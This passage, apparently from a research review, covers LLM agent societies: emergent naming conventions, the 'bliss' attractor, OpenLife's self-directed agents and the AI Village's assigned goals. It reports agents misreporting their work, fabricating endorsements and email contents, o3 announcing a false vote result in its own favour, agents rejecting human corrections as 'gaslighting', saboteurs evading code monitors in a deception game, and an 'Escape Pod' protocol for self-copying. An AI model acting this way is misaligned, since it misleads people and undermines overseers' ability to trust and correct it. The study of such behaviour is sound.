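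A simplified calculation shows why the size of the committed minority matters so much. Suppose an ordinary agent plays whichever letter its last five partners used most. With 6 committed agents in a group of 24, each partner has a 6 in 23 chance of being committed, so there is about a 12% chance that at least three of the last five were committed. With 3 committed agents, the chance is about 2%. Halving the minority therefore makes conversion about one-sixth as likely, and agents that do convert are likely to meet the old letter again and switch back.

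*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports a partial repeat. Six committed agents in a group of 24 completely replaced an established convention within 162 interactions, an average of 13 to 14 per agent. The models that reached agreement did so 2 to 28 times faster than the simple mathematical version of the game.

Other work limits how far the original result extends. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) mixed models from the same family and found, across seven families, that the stronger model's preferred name took over. It suggests this happens because models repeat the majority name in their memory, and larger models do so more consistently. The habit that spreads in a server with mixed models may therefore be the strongest model's. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) gave each of 16 agents only three fixed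 neighbours, and reports that some groups agreed while others fragmented. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) reports that chance plays a smaller part in larger groups, so a convention in a small group may depend heavily on luck.

### Did the agents already know the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, dispute that these conventions arise spontaneously. The models' training data probably includes decades of research on coordination games. Barrie and Törnberg gave the game's rules to 14 models, ten times each. Most identified it as a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice, and many predicted that the players would settle on one option. A group of agents drawing on this training data would look the same from outside as a group discovering a convention.

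They also object that the simulation discards alternatives after a match, which makes repeating the matched letter trivial. In the classic naming game, players do keep a list of words and delete all but the matched one after a success.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues argue that repeating a successful choice explains how a pair agrees but not how a group does. If every pair kept its first successful letter, the group would stay divided among several letters. They also asked the models whether they were playing one opponent or a whole population, and the models always answered one opponent. A model following a script to keep the winning convention also wouldn't let a committed minority overturn it.

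The published probabilities support the reply on this point. Agent D had succeeded with M, yet after a single failure it had an 84% chance of switching to Q. But Barrie and Törnberg could still be right about individual agents, which may well have learned from their training to repeat successes and copy others after failures. In that case, the group's agreement would still be emergent, although the habits that produce it would come from training.

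### Two copies left to talk

Conversations can also converge when every participant runs on the same model and has no reward to pursue. In 2025 Anthropic connected two copies of Claude Opus 4 and gave them open-ended prompts such as "You have complete freedom." According to a passage quoted in Nautilus's *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out?*, the copies quickly turned to philosophical questions about consciousness in 90 to 100 percent of the conversations. One of the experimenters told Asterisk, in *Claude Finds God*, that basically all the conversations went on to spirals of gratitude and then to something like "spiritual bliss". A sample in *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* ends with folded-hands emojis and the stage direction "Perfect stillness".

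Ko and Geiping cite the blogger Scott Alexander's explanation that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tendencies. If every message were 5% warmer than the last, the thirtieth would be about four times as warm as the first. In a chat with a person, the person usually changes the subject long before the thirtieth message.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues repeated the experiment with seven newer models, running five 60-message conversations for each. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached the meditative state in the first half of the conversation and stayed in it. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. The state therefore also occurs in models from other developers, and not consistently in Anthropic's. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge which conversations qualified, so the exact boundaries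 depend on its classifications.

The setting also affects where a conversation ends up. In Ko and Geiping's debates, each model paired with a copy of itself also tended towards a recognisable endpoint, but the conversations stayed on social and policy questions. Two agents repairing a website have much less opportunity to drift towards silence and gratitude.

### Does a spreading style make a culture?

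Some participants in Act I thought they were watching a culture form. ampdot cited a post announcing "the birth of AIs evolving their own culture", which had 240,000 views, and predicted that the group's "cultural DNA" would come to store a lot of information. The best argument for this view is that participants saw much more than they published. ampdot said the short excerpts couldn't capture trends that developed over time, and janus had spent weeks talking to language models mainly through Act I.

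Barrie and Törnberg's objection is stronger here than in the naming game. Another post that ampdot cited described AIs that plotted a revolution, had second thoughts and tried to hide the evidence. Like the philosophical posts on Moltbook, their behaviour could come from training data. Such a story is also easy to continue in a Discord channel full of people interested in strange AI behaviour. People also chose which logs to share, and presumably chose the striking ones.

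It seems reasonable to call a shared habit a culture only if it outlasts the messages that started it, spreads to newcomers, and differs between groups that began alike. The naming game meets the first and third conditions, though the shared habit is only the choice of a letter. A convention persists long after the opening rounds have dropped out of every agent's five-round memory, and repeated runs don't always settle on the same letter. The bliss conversations don't meet the third condition. Separate pairs of copies keep arriving at the same themes, and since the pairs have no history in common, the most likely source is the model they share.

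Nobody can rerun Act I to see whether the same members would develop different habits. Its logs could show whether a habit lasted after the original messages had left the context window, but ampdot published no such analysis. Even a positive result would need careful interpretation. If a joke or a manner of speaking moved from one channel to another, people who read both probably carried it, since the agents kept no history between channels.

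## How long-running agents become distinct and form relationships

People who run groups of agents for months often report that each agent develops its own interests and its own place in the group. If agents copy what they read, they should instead end up sounding alike. In OpenLife, Masumori and colleagues ran agents without an assigned task and kept enough records to check these impressions.

### Six agents on a budget

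The six OpenLife agents ran on models from four families. The agents sami and uro used Claude Sonnet 4.6, liv and ne used Gemini 3.1 Pro, the agent called me used GPT-5.4, and nyx used Gemma 4 26B, a smaller model that ran locally. Over about twelve weeks they wrote about 10,500 Discord messages. The full transcripts contain about 70,000 assistant turns (single model outputs), so the agents did most of their work outside the chat.

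Masumori and colleagues wanted the agents to have to earn their survival. Each agent started with $600, paid for every call to a model, and would shut down if it ran out of money. None earned enough to keep running before that money ran out. From 9 May 2026 the researchers paid an allowance of $15 a day, so the experiment no longer tested whether an agent could survive on its earnings.

The researchers report only one sale. On day 79, sami compiled its essays into a short book, *Living AI: 20 Essays*, and put it on a payment platform. Six days later, in mid-June, a stranger bought a copy for $5, a third of one day's allowance. Earning money was hard partly because phone verification and CAPTCHA tests keep agents out of most ways to do it online. The researchers also noticed that models that solve assigned problems well are much worse at finding useful problems for themselves.

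### How a memory becomes an identity

OpenLife's memory graph links short statements, each of which records an event, a fact, a way of doing something or a description of the agent itself. A language model decides which statements to link, how they are related (one may have caused the other, for example) and how strongly. Because these links are based on meaning, OpenLife can connect a submission with its later rejection even if the two statements share hardly any words. Many other graph memories instead strengthen a link whenever two items appear together. After ten weeks, the main part of sami's graph held 2,690 statements and names, with 10,210 links. A clustering program divided it into 28 themes, and a language model labelled one of them "Monetization Dead Ends".

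Background processes then condense the graph into a few files. One process pairs actions with their outcomes, has a model appraise them in words, and adds recurring lessons to a file called POLICY. Another proposes edits to SOUL and IDENTITY. Since the agent rereads these files whenever it wakes, its past actions shape how it describes itself, which shapes what it does next. Small early differences can grow this way. For example, an agent that composes two pieces of music may note that it makes music, which makes it more likely to compose a third. The agent uro eventually composed more than a thousand pieces.

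The name sami came out of the same process. The first agent chose it after the researchers lengthened the costly five-minute heartbeat, and rewrote its SOUL file around a greeting: "To the next self who wakes up: good morning. Start reading here." Masumori and colleagues don't regard this as proof of a stable identity, but the greeting accurately describes how the harness works.

### Measuring distinctness

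To measure whether the agents had grown apart, the researchers converted their writing into numbers with an embedding program, as Ko and Geiping did with their debates, and calculated a silhouette score. For any one text, a is its average distance from the same agent's other texts, and b is its average distance from the texts of the nearest other agent:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Suppose a text lies 0.4 from its author's other texts on average and 0.5 from those of the nearest other agent. Then s = (0.5 − 0.4) / 0.5 = 0.2, so the text is somewhat closer to its author's work than to anyone else's. If the two distances were equal, s would be 0, and the distances wouldn't identify the author. The highest possible score is 1, and a negative score means the text is closer to another agent's work. Averaging s over many texts shows how easily the agents can be told apart.

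The average for work that agents did without an incoming message was near zero in early April, peaked in mid-May and then settled well above its starting level. The average for Discord conversation stayed near zero throughout. Masumori and colleagues conclude that the agents converge on a shared manner in chat and differ in what they do alone.

A simpler explanation for the chat result, though, is that the measure depends mainly on content, and agents answering the same question write about the same subject. Each could have kept a recognisable manner that the score didn't capture. For the same reason, the score's rise in self-directed work shows that the agents took up different concerns, and the researchers avoid calling this a difference in personality.

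Distinctness peaked within a few weeks of the late-April prompt change that removed the clause against independent goals. The new prompt also told the agents that they were "artificial life, living in the real world" instead of personal assistants, and spontaneous activity rose steeply afterwards. An agent told to stay silent when idle has little chance to develop its own interests, so the new prompt may have made the differences between agents possible. The agents could also find out about the project online, and several discussed it. Any claim that they came to care about their own survival unprompted is therefore very weak.

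The finding that the agents became different from each other is harder to attribute to the new description, because all six received it. The description can explain why they became more active and perhaps why sami wrote about living AI, but not why one agent wrote essays while another composed music. The agents must have differed in some other way, and the obvious candidates are their models and histories.

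### The part that comes from the model

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, looked for habits specific to each model by running agents without other agents present. He ran six models three times each, with ten cycles per run. At the end of each cycle, the harness fed the agent's output back to it. The agent could store memories and message a human operator, who answered but usually didn't start conversations. Its prompt included the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want."

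Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns:

| Pattern | Runs | Models | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a project | 7 | GPT-5 (3), o3 (3), Grok 4 (1) | Designing and debugging a search algorithm based on ant trails |
| Experimenting on itself | 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 (2), Gemini 2.5 Pro (1), Grok 4 (1) | Predicting its own next action, then finding the prediction wrong |
| Philosophising about its own nature | 7 | Claude Opus 4.1 (3), Gemini 2.5 Pro (2), Claude Sonnet 4 (1), Grok 4 (1) | Comparing its identity to a jazz improvisation |

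Three of the six models each repeated a single pattern in all three of their runs. If each run had fallen into one of the three patterns at random, the chance of at least three models doing this would have been only about 2%. The model therefore affects which pattern appears, although three runs are too few to show how consistently any one model keeps to its pattern. Low randomness settings could also have made repeated runs more alike, but they can't be the whole explanation, because Grok 4 had the lowest possible setting and still produced all three patterns.

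The set-up left an agent with few subjects other than itself, because its prompt described it as an autonomous agent that exists in cycles and it had no files to work on. The operator's answers also influenced what an agent focused on. When one Opus agent asked about the "win condition" of their exchange, the operator replied that it wasn't an infinite game, "since I'm mortal", and the agent spent the rest of the run on how finitude creates meaning.

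*Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026), a newer experiment, gave idle agents something to do. It placed ten models in folders of realistic public-service records, such as a city's budget proposals or a hospital's staffing tables, that contained unfinished business, including pending reviews and gaps in the data. In 1,800 runs with open-ended prompts, among them "Do what you want.", agents read the records 96.9% of the time. But in 80.3% of the runs, they wrote no file and continued until they hit the limit on turns or time. In about a third of the runs, the agent said it needed an instruction, although it had no way to ask for one.

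Results again varied more between models than between prompts. The share of runs that produced a file or a self-chosen task ranged from zero for Gemma 3 12B to 90% for Apertus 8B, though more than half of Apertus's runs produced only boilerplate. The ten models ranked in much the same order when the folder was empty (correlation 0.79).

Claude Sonnet 4 behaved differently in the two experiments. In all three of Szeider's runs, it examined or philosophised about itself. In the experiment with public records, it typically read each file once, wrote one summary and stopped, and it produced something in only 32.2% of runs. What a model does when left alone therefore depends on what the harness offers as well as on the model's own tendencies. OpenLife's agents had websites, a music-making habit and a prompt about being alive, which may be why they did so much more than Kozachek and Srivastava's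 agents.

### The part that comes from history

In OpenLife, sami and uro shared a model, as did liv and ne, so comparing the agents within each pair would help separate the effects of an agent's history from those of its model. But the published score pools all six agents. Other experiments make the comparison more cleanly by starting with identical copies of an agent.

*Is this machine playing?* (2026) placed 13 Claude Opus 4.7 agents alone on separate copies of a simulated island. All started with the same files and ran for 30 hours. Every hour, the harness cleared each agent's session and restored its island, but the agents still recorded different activities and techniques in their memories. They used the same model and never met, so agents can diverge without different models or contact with other agents. Chance differences in what an agent tries first, preserved in its memory, seem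 to be enough.

Alisch and colleagues tested the effect of memory by moving it from one agent to another. Their agents all ran on the same model, and each had a fixed persona prompt and a memory it wrote itself. The researchers added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona, whose answers to personality tests fell far outside the range of the others. When they gave its memory to twenty ordinary agents that kept their own personas, the recipients' answers moved about 60% of the way towards the authoritarian agent's. Swapping the persona instead of the memory moved the answers almost as far.

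In a separate test, two agents in a running world exchanged memories and conversation records. From the next turn on, each behaved as the other had. These results make it plausible that an OpenLife agent's files account for much of its individuality. However, all twenty transplants used the same extreme donor, and a milder agent's memories might have less influence. Persona and memory also aren't fully separate, because the authoritarian persona had written the authoritarian memories.

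### Hubs, connectors and the edge of the group

Distinct interests are one kind of difference. An agent can also occupy a distinct position in the group, which Masumori and colleagues measured with a graph of mentions and replies. Each mention or reply is an arrow from the agent that wrote it to the agent it addressed. An agent's in-degree is the number of arrows pointing at it, and its out-degree is the number it sends. Suppose three agents exchange five messages:

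1. B mentions A.
2. C replies to A.
3. B mentions C.
4. A replies to B.
5. B replies to A.

| Agent | In-degree | Out-degree |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 (messages 1, 2 and 5) | 1 (message 4) |
| B | 1 (message 4) | 3 (messages 1, 3 and 5) |
| C | 1 (message 3) | 1 (message 2) |

In the example, A is the hub because the others address it most, B is the connector because it addresses the others most, and C is at the edge. In OpenLife, sami was the hub, liv was the connector and nyx was at the edge. The published graph links two participants only if there were at least three mentions or replies between them. Under that rule, only A and B would be linked in the example if messages in both directions are counted.

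These positions have several possible causes. The agent sami joined the group first, which may have made it the obvious one to address. The agent at the edge, nyx, ran on the smallest known model in the group, on the researchers' own hardware. OpenClaw's defaults may also reinforce a hub, because running an agent when somebody mentions it gives a popular agent more turns to speak. Because there was only one group and one run, nobody can tell whether another agent would have become the hub if it had arrived first.

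Degree is also a weak measure of relationships because it sums an agent's messages across all its partners. An agent that exchanges 100 messages with one partner has the same degree as one that exchanges ten messages with each of ten partners.

### Trust and vouching

The agents' handling of trust comes closer to a relationship, since they treat some partners differently from others. The agent liv ran a command using an API key (a kind of password for an online service) from an unsolicited email before checking who had sent it. The agent sami built a small game, *30 Minutes*, largely because a stranger on a forum asked for one. Neither mistake caused a disaster, but afterwards the agents began recording a trust level for each contact and checking results instead of taking claims at face value. In *Emergence World*, by contrast, the platform provides trust levels from the start.

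Some of this knowledge became shared. When one agent exposed a fraudulent marketplace for odd jobs, the group flagged it so that the others wouldn't have to discover the fraud for themselves. The agents also wanted a way to tell an autonomous agent from a person who prompts a model by hand and passes off the output as an agent's. The others adopted a scheme from sami in which an agent can offer three kinds of evidence:

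- a credential it obtained by getting through a login system unaided;
- an unbroken record of running on its own budget;
- signatures from established agents that recognise it as the same continuing agent.

The agents sign each other's memory hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and almost any change to the file produces a different code, so others can use a signed hash to check that a memory is the one the agent's peers signed. The agents also added a protocol called Escape Pod, which requires the group to agree that an agent's host machine has failed before an encrypted copy of the agent may move elsewhere.

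No experimenter assigned this work, which makes it one of the better candidates for emergent behaviour in OpenLife. The agents' choice to write about continuity and survival is less surprising, because they read in every prompt that they were artificial life and would shut down without money. The researchers also helped to build what the agents designed by making changes they requested. Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that none of these systems is complete.

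### Whether similar agents form ties

Six agents are too few to show what draws particular partners together. Alisch and colleagues studied this in ten runs of the same 50-agent world, where agents chose freely between a public feed, private messages and group chats. In every run, agents contacted many others at first and then settled on a few partners. In a given hour, a pair in contact had a 57% chance of falling silent and a 4% chance of becoming a lasting tie. Pairs that fell silent almost never resumed contact.

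After crossing the seven-hour threshold, a lasting tie had an 81% chance of continuing for each further hour, so it continued for about five more hours on average. "Lasting" is relative to a world that ran for about three days.

Some pairs of agents formed lasting ties in run after run. Pairs that did so in at least five of the ten runs were 2.7 times as common as they would be if each agent kept its usual number of partners but paired up at random. Each agent starts with the same persona in every run, so something in the personas evidently makes certain pairings more likely. Similarity of personality doesn't explain the pattern, since it didn't predict ties on any of the personality tests.

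The tone of two agents' first two hours of contact predicted whether they would form a lasting tie. Alisch and colleagues estimated the emotions and traits each agent expressed from the model's internal activity. Pairs whose expressed traits were alike and unusually strong formed a lasting tie 1.3 times as often as the average pair, and strongly mismatched pairs about 0.6 times as often. Since the average rate was 4.2%, these rates were roughly 5.5% and 2.5%, so most well-matched pairs still didn't form a lasting tie. Tone also predicted no better than a count of how much the two agents talked once they had met. The effect of tone didn't appear in ten runs with another model, Llama 4 Scout, and the researchers have shown pairs re-forming only in their main set-up.

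Similarity seems to matter more on Chirper.ai, the social network for agents that Hashemi and Macy studied. Its agents choose from a menu of actions like those on X, such as posting, searching, replying and following, and most start with a backstory that describes their character. The posts date from April 2023 to May 2024, so older models wrote them. An agent's posts were on average 1.91 times as similar to those of agents it followed as to those of agents it didn't. Hashemi and Macy conclude from this that agents choose to follow agents that are already similar to them. But their published formula averages each agent's posts without excluding those written after the follow, so some of the similarity may have developed later.

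The difference from the 50-agent world may come from how agents find each other. A Chirper.ai agent can search for a word or browse trending topics, and so find others posting about the same thing. Following an agent also takes a single action, while a lasting tie in the 50-agent world takes seven hours of contact. Both kinds of tie were associated with similarities in what agents wrote, with similar posts for following and a similar tone for lasting contact. Similar personality scores did not predict ties.

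Even on Chirper.ai, agents sorted themselves only weakly by politics. Assortativity between liberal and conservative agents was 0.13, compared with 0.58 in a human network. A score of 1 means that members link only to their own group, and 0 means that group makes no difference to whom they link to.

### Drifting from the script

Over the year, Chirper.ai agents' posts became less similar to their backstories, while agents connected by a follow grew more alike. Hashemi and Macy also trained a program to predict whether an agent leaned liberal or conservative. It scored 64.2 out of 100 on a standard measure of accuracy when given only the agent's backstory, and 69.2 when also given the posts and opinions of the agent's neighbours. Neighbours influencing each other could explain the improvement, but so could agents following those who already agree with them. The researchers call their study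 descriptive and don't claim to have shown the cause.

Themes may spread further when they start with a well-connected agent. The hashtag #AIRights began with an agent that had 71 followers and followed 74 others, about twice the average, and 1,833 agents took part. #KillAllHumans began with an agent that had 9 followers and followed 12, and it reached only 91 agents. The content of the hashtags explains this difference equally well, since developers train models to avoid calls for violence, and two hashtags are too few to tell which explanation is right.

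The growing similarity on Chirper.ai is compatible with the growing distinctness in OpenLife. Hashemi and Macy compared agents that were already connected, and connected agents can become more alike while separate clusters become more different. They also measured public posts, which agents write after reading what others have posted. In OpenLife, the agents became more distinct only in the work they did without an incoming message, and their public conversation was as uniform in June as in April.

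## How agents pursue an assigned goal among people

OpenLife's agents had no assigned goal against which to measure their success. In the AI Village, the organisers post a goal in the group chat, and an observer can later count the money raised or the people who turned up. AI Digest has run the Village every weekday since 1 April 2025. In AI Digest's own review of the year, *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky counts 16 goals and 19 models in the first nine months, with each goal taking 20 to 80 hours of running time.

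Each agent has a computer and a Google account, and its notes carry over from one goal to the next. AI Digest adds a new model whenever a leading developer releases one. It has also retired a few, including Grok 4, which couldn't operate the tools, and OpenAI's o3, which kept spreading false information. Binksmith says the organisers send a kickoff message and between one and four steering messages in a 20-hour week.

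### From a goal to a park in San Francisco

In May 2025 the organisers asked the four agents then in the Village to choose their next goal. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, the agents proposed an interactive story. The organisers hinted that this was unambitious for leading models, and the agents combined it with a suggestion from Twitter to hold an event for 100 people. The goal became "Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person."

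GPT-4.1 quickly wrote the whole story, *Resonance*, in the chat. Claude Sonnet 3.7 turned it into slides, and Gemini 2.5 Pro made pictures. Meanwhile, o3 invented a budget and started looking for a venue.

The agents' search for a venue lasted weeks, but they sent few emails. In 26 days, o3 sent one email to a venue, Sonnet sent three, and Claude Opus 4, which joined partway through, sent four. One venue cost $7,500. When the Oakland library didn't answer, Opus concluded that somebody would have to phone, which none of the agents could do. Sonnet asked the organisers to call, while o3 insisted that it was handling the matter. A viewer offered to make the call, then pointed out that the library took bookings online. By day 20 the organisers had lost patience and asked the agents to pick a park instead. o3 chose Dolores Park.

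Then o3 referred to a mailing list of 93 people that didn't exist. Sonnet responded by creating an empty file with a suitable name. All four agents spent four days trying to recover its contents, although several people in the chat repeatedly told them the list had never existed. Opus eventually rebuilt the list from its own mailbox and got the addresses of the other agents and the help desk. The search took more than eight of the roughly 48 hours spent on the goal.

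The organisers provided a live stream but left the agents to find someone to run the event on site. Sonnet asked on Twitter, and Larissa Schiavo volunteered. When somebody else told Sonnet that the sign-up form was broken, Sonnet fixed it. On 18 June, 23 people gathered in the park, listened to Schiavo read the story and voted on what should happen at its branching points.

Opus also tried to order cheese pizza for them. A few minutes later three cheese pizzas arrived, but they came from a nearby running group that had some left over. Anyone reading only the agents' logs could easily have credited Opus with the delivery.

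The agents produced the story, the slides, the form and the publicity. The organisers decided to stop looking for a venue, which probably saved the event.

### Results with and without people in the chat

Tekofsky's review groups the results of 2025 by whether people could write in the agents' chat.

| Goal in 2025 | People in the chat | Agents and daily hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise money for charity, April to May | Yes | 4 agents, two hours | $1,984 |
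| Celebrate a story with 100 people, May to June | Yes | 4 agents, two hours | 23 guests |
| Sell merchandise, June to July | Until partway through | 4 agents, two hours | About $200 in sales |
| Run a study with human participants, September | No | 6 agents, three hours | 39 participants |
| Write for readers on Substack, late 2025 | No | About 10 agents, four to five hours | 98 subscribers in a week for the most popular newsletter |

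The table can't show how much the people in the chat contributed, because almost everything else changed too. The later agents were newer models, there were more of them, and they ran for longer each day. Newsletter subscribers also can't be compared with dollars raised for charity. The review says the chat closed midway through the merchandise contest, so those sales came both before and after the closing, though Binksmith dates the closing to August.

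People also remained part of the experiment after the chat closed. Viewers bought the T-shirts and read the newsletters, and the organisers still stepped in. A fair comparison would require giving the same models the same goal several times, with the chat open in some runs and closed in others.

### The fundraiser a year later

The closest thing to a repeat came in April 2026, when the organisers set the charity goal again with newer models and a similar number of hours. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* reports that the 2025 agents raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium, well short of the $7,000 target recorded in AI Digest's copy of one agent's memory. The 2026 agents raised far less, collecting $510 for Doctors Without Borders.

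The agents raised less money than in 2025, even though their materials were much better. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, lists several websites, a promotional video and a quiz. Her main explanation is that fewer people were watching, and viewers had given most of the 2025 total. Visitors could no longer talk to the agents, and a fundraiser run by AI was no longer a novelty.

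The agents also aimed most of their promotion at other agents, who were unlikely to donate. Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments on ClawPrint, a small blogging site for agents. Kozobarich adds that the agents expected people to distrust an AI-run campaign and worked harder to make the donation records checkable than to reach donors. Rules against contacting strangers also made donors harder to reach.

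A low target may also have played a part. Until day 378 of the Village, nearly two weeks into the campaign, the agents believed that the 2025 total was $232, a figure they had seen on one agent's page. AI Digest's *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can* (2026), a summary written by a Claude model and published with a warning about possible errors, reports that the campaign had raised $300 when an organiser corrected them. An update that Gemini 3.1 Pro (bot) (2026) posted on the Effective Altruism Forum gives $115 on day 371. The agents therefore raised $185 in the seven days before the correction and $210 in the ten days after it. The correction multiplied their target by eight but evidently didn't bring in money faster. However, the organisers added an approval step for contacting strangers on the same day, which may have cancelled out any extra effort.

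A second repeat also had a disappointing turnout. In AI Digest's *Organise an event!* (2026), four newer agents had $1,000 and a week of Schiavo's time to organise an event in San Francisco. More than 70 people signed up and 15 came, compared with 23 at a park the year before. The two disappointing turnouts fit the view that public attention affected attendance more than the agents' ability did, though two cases don't establish a trend.

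### Who did the work, and who waited

In the 2025 fundraiser, Sonnet 3.7 set up the first donation page, ran the Twitter account, hosted a question session and sent a press release. The agents had divided the social networks among themselves, but Reddit suspended o1 for being a bot, and only Sonnet kept a campaign going. GPT-4o kept pausing itself for reasons the organisers never found. Several agents duplicated one another's records of the money raised.

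The imbalance raises the question of whether the group achieved anything its best member couldn't have done alone. AI Digest tried a few of the Village's goals with a single agent, and Tekofsky reports in her review that one agent was typically about as effective as the whole Village. She gives no figures for these runs.

Sharing information did help in one contest, where agents competed to complete the most games in a week. Agents announced which games they were beating, and others switched to those games and scored higher. When the organisers repeated the contest without the shared messages, agents stayed with whatever game they had tried first. This is one of the few claims about group behaviour that the Village can support with a comparison run. The same chat also spread the belief in the 93-person list.

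The 2026 event shows how the harness can cause waiting and duplication. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a one-page guide for Schiavo's helpers, and Gemini 3.5 Flash immediately announced the same file as its own contribution. During the live welcome, Opus took 69 seconds to answer its cue because it was rewriting its memory. Kimi K2.6 went silent in the middle of a demonstration and later gave the same reason. Agents in the Village can't follow the chat while condensing their notes, though a guest might have taken these silences for nerves or rudeness.

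Agents can also look busy while they wait. In the 2026 fundraiser, GPT-5.4 repeatedly searched the Village's history to check what was going on, which Tekofsky compares to refreshing an inbox.

### The study that lost its experiment

In September 2025 the organisers asked the agents for an experiment on human subjects, and the agents decided to study how far people trust an AI's recommendations. Tekofsky recounts in *Research Robots* that Claude Opus 4.1 first called for 90 experimental conditions (different versions of what a participant sees) and 126 participants, or fewer than two people per condition. Sonnet 3.7 added in-person sessions, but the agents had no rooms or money for them.

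The organisers worried that the agents would promise participants payment, confidentiality and an ethics review that didn't exist. They sent three messages to prevent this, suggested a simpler design, and reminded the agents that they could recruit through Twitter, email and human helpers. These turned out to be the most effective methods, so the organisers deserve some of the credit for the 39 participants, even though the chat was closed.

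The simpler design had 18 conditions. The survey asked for the last digit of each participant's birth year, which was supposed to determine their condition, but Opus never added the step that used the digit. According to AI Digest, it noticed only when it exported the finished data, and by then there was nothing to compare. Even a working survey would have put only about two people in each condition.

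Tekofsky concludes that the agents could design a good experiment but could only carry out a bad one. While cutting the plan down to something they could run, they merged the recruitment form with the experiment itself. The survey still looked finished and the number of responses kept rising, so the agents saw no sign of trouble in the measures they were watching.

### Invented facts

Over two weeks in autumn 2025, four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Tekofsky found false claims in most of them. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. This episode included the poverty project, in which agents presented a rejection from Heifer International as an endorsement.

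The Heifer claims could be traced to one agent's misreading of a reply, but the emails promoting a word puzzle to journalists became inaccurate without any such misreading, usually after five to ten messages. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that major healthcare organisations had adopted the game, Opus 4.1 wrote that teachers were using it as a warm-up, and Sonnet 3.7 supplied testimonials. In its recorded reasoning, Sonnet listed user growth figures simply as something that would "demonstrate relevance". Promotional letters normally contain endorsements and statistics, so a model writing one may produce them whether or not they exist.

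AI Digest searched 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning for deliberate deception. It found 64 cases, or about one in 1,700, in which an agent stated that it would make something up and then did so, for example by reporting a fake web address. The count includes only stated intentions, and most of the false claims in the emails came with no such statement. AI Digest may also have missed intentions that the summaries left out.

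o3 had its own route to falsehood. When it lacked a piece of information, it filled in a plausible placeholder, and the note that the information was invented seems to have disappeared when its memory was condensed. Some of its errors also happened to keep it in charge. During the preparations for the park event, viewers pressed the agents to vote on whether o3 should go on leading them, and o3 announced a result in its own favour. Sonnet checked and found that 9 of the 13 votes were against it. Tekofsky declines to call this lying, because nobody found a stated intention behind it.

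People can correct such errors only if the agents accept the correction. Kozobarich describes agents who spent a day looking for a document they had made up. When humans told them they had invented it, the agents took this as gaslighting. An agent later described the incident in a history of the Village as a formative moment, when the agents chose to trust their shared experience over official statements.

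### A game that required deception

Early in 2026 the organisers directly asked agents to deceive each other. Tekofsky's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* describes how 12 agents built a role-playing computer game together. At the start of each day, every agent secretly rolled a die, and any agent that rolled a 1 became a saboteur for that day. A saboteur had to get a recognisable reference to an egg into the game without being caught. The others could call up to four meetings a day and vote a suspect out. If the die had six sides, there would be two saboteurs a day on average, and none on about one day in nine.

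Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded at the sabotage task, each on its second attempt. The agents had built programs to search new code for words connected with eggs, and Opus 4.6 got past them by drawing an egg shape instead of writing a word. The other agents caught Haiku 4.5, which had announced its plan in the group chat, as well as GPT-5.1, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 had at first refused on ethical grounds to sabotage anything, and Sonnet 4.5 refused the next day, which resembles the spread of refusals reported from Act I. Both accepted the task when they drew the role again.

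The results don't support ranking the models by skill at deception, because the die gave them unequal chances to deceive and some never had to try. They also don't show that the agents would deceive anyone without being told to.

In the most worrying part of the game, GPT-5 was innocent but drew suspicion because a technical fault had kept it quiet. DeepSeek-V3.2 then examined the spacing in one of GPT-5's scripts, assigned the letters E and G to the irregular gaps, and presented the result as a possible hidden egg. The vote to remove GPT-5 was unanimous. In another round, Sonnet 4.5 revealed in the chat that it was a saboteur, then denied having said it. According to Kozobarich, the agent that had noticed the confession eventually apologised for spreading unverified information, even though another agent had produced the timestamped log.

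### Model or memory

In 2025, Claude agents did best at nearly every goal. The review names two clear exceptions, o3's win in a debating contest and DeepSeek's in a chess tournament, where it let a chess program choose its moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro was known for despairing. It spent most of two weeks failing to list a product for sale, blamed faulty software for its own misplaced clicks, and published an appeal for help as a "trapped AI".

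The Village has only one copy of most models, though, so it's hard to distinguish a model's habits from the effects of one agent's history. Tekofsky acknowledges that Gemini had filled its memory with reports of broken buttons, which may have led it to interpret each new misclick as another fault. A fresh copy might have behaved differently. The organisers ran a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 in a different harness for four months and informally noticed no major difference in competence.

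Outside researchers can now check such impressions, because AI Digest has released more than a year of transcripts on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Binksmith suggests measuring which agents exaggerate their successes most and how cooperation changes over time. Most of the Village's published claims about character rest on selected episodes, so these measurements would be an improvement.

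### People who never agreed to take part

Viewers who joined the chat had chosen to deal with the agents, unlike the people the agents emailed. During the study on trust, Opus 4.1 emailed more than 25 professors and got almost no response. The emails to charities and journalists followed a few weeks later.

In the week of Christmas 2025, the goal was "Do random acts of kindness!", which the agents interpreted largely as sending thank-you letters. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, reconstructed one case from the Village's public logs. On Christmas morning, Opus 4.5 emailed the creators of three programming languages in 29 minutes. The third was Rob Pike, a co-creator of Go, whose email address it extracted from the public record of a code change. It took several short sessions to write and send him the message. Opus recorded the act as complete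 after checking, among other things, that the number of emails in its Sent folder had risen from 58 to 59. Every item on its checklist was about whether the message had gone out, rather than whether Pike would want it.

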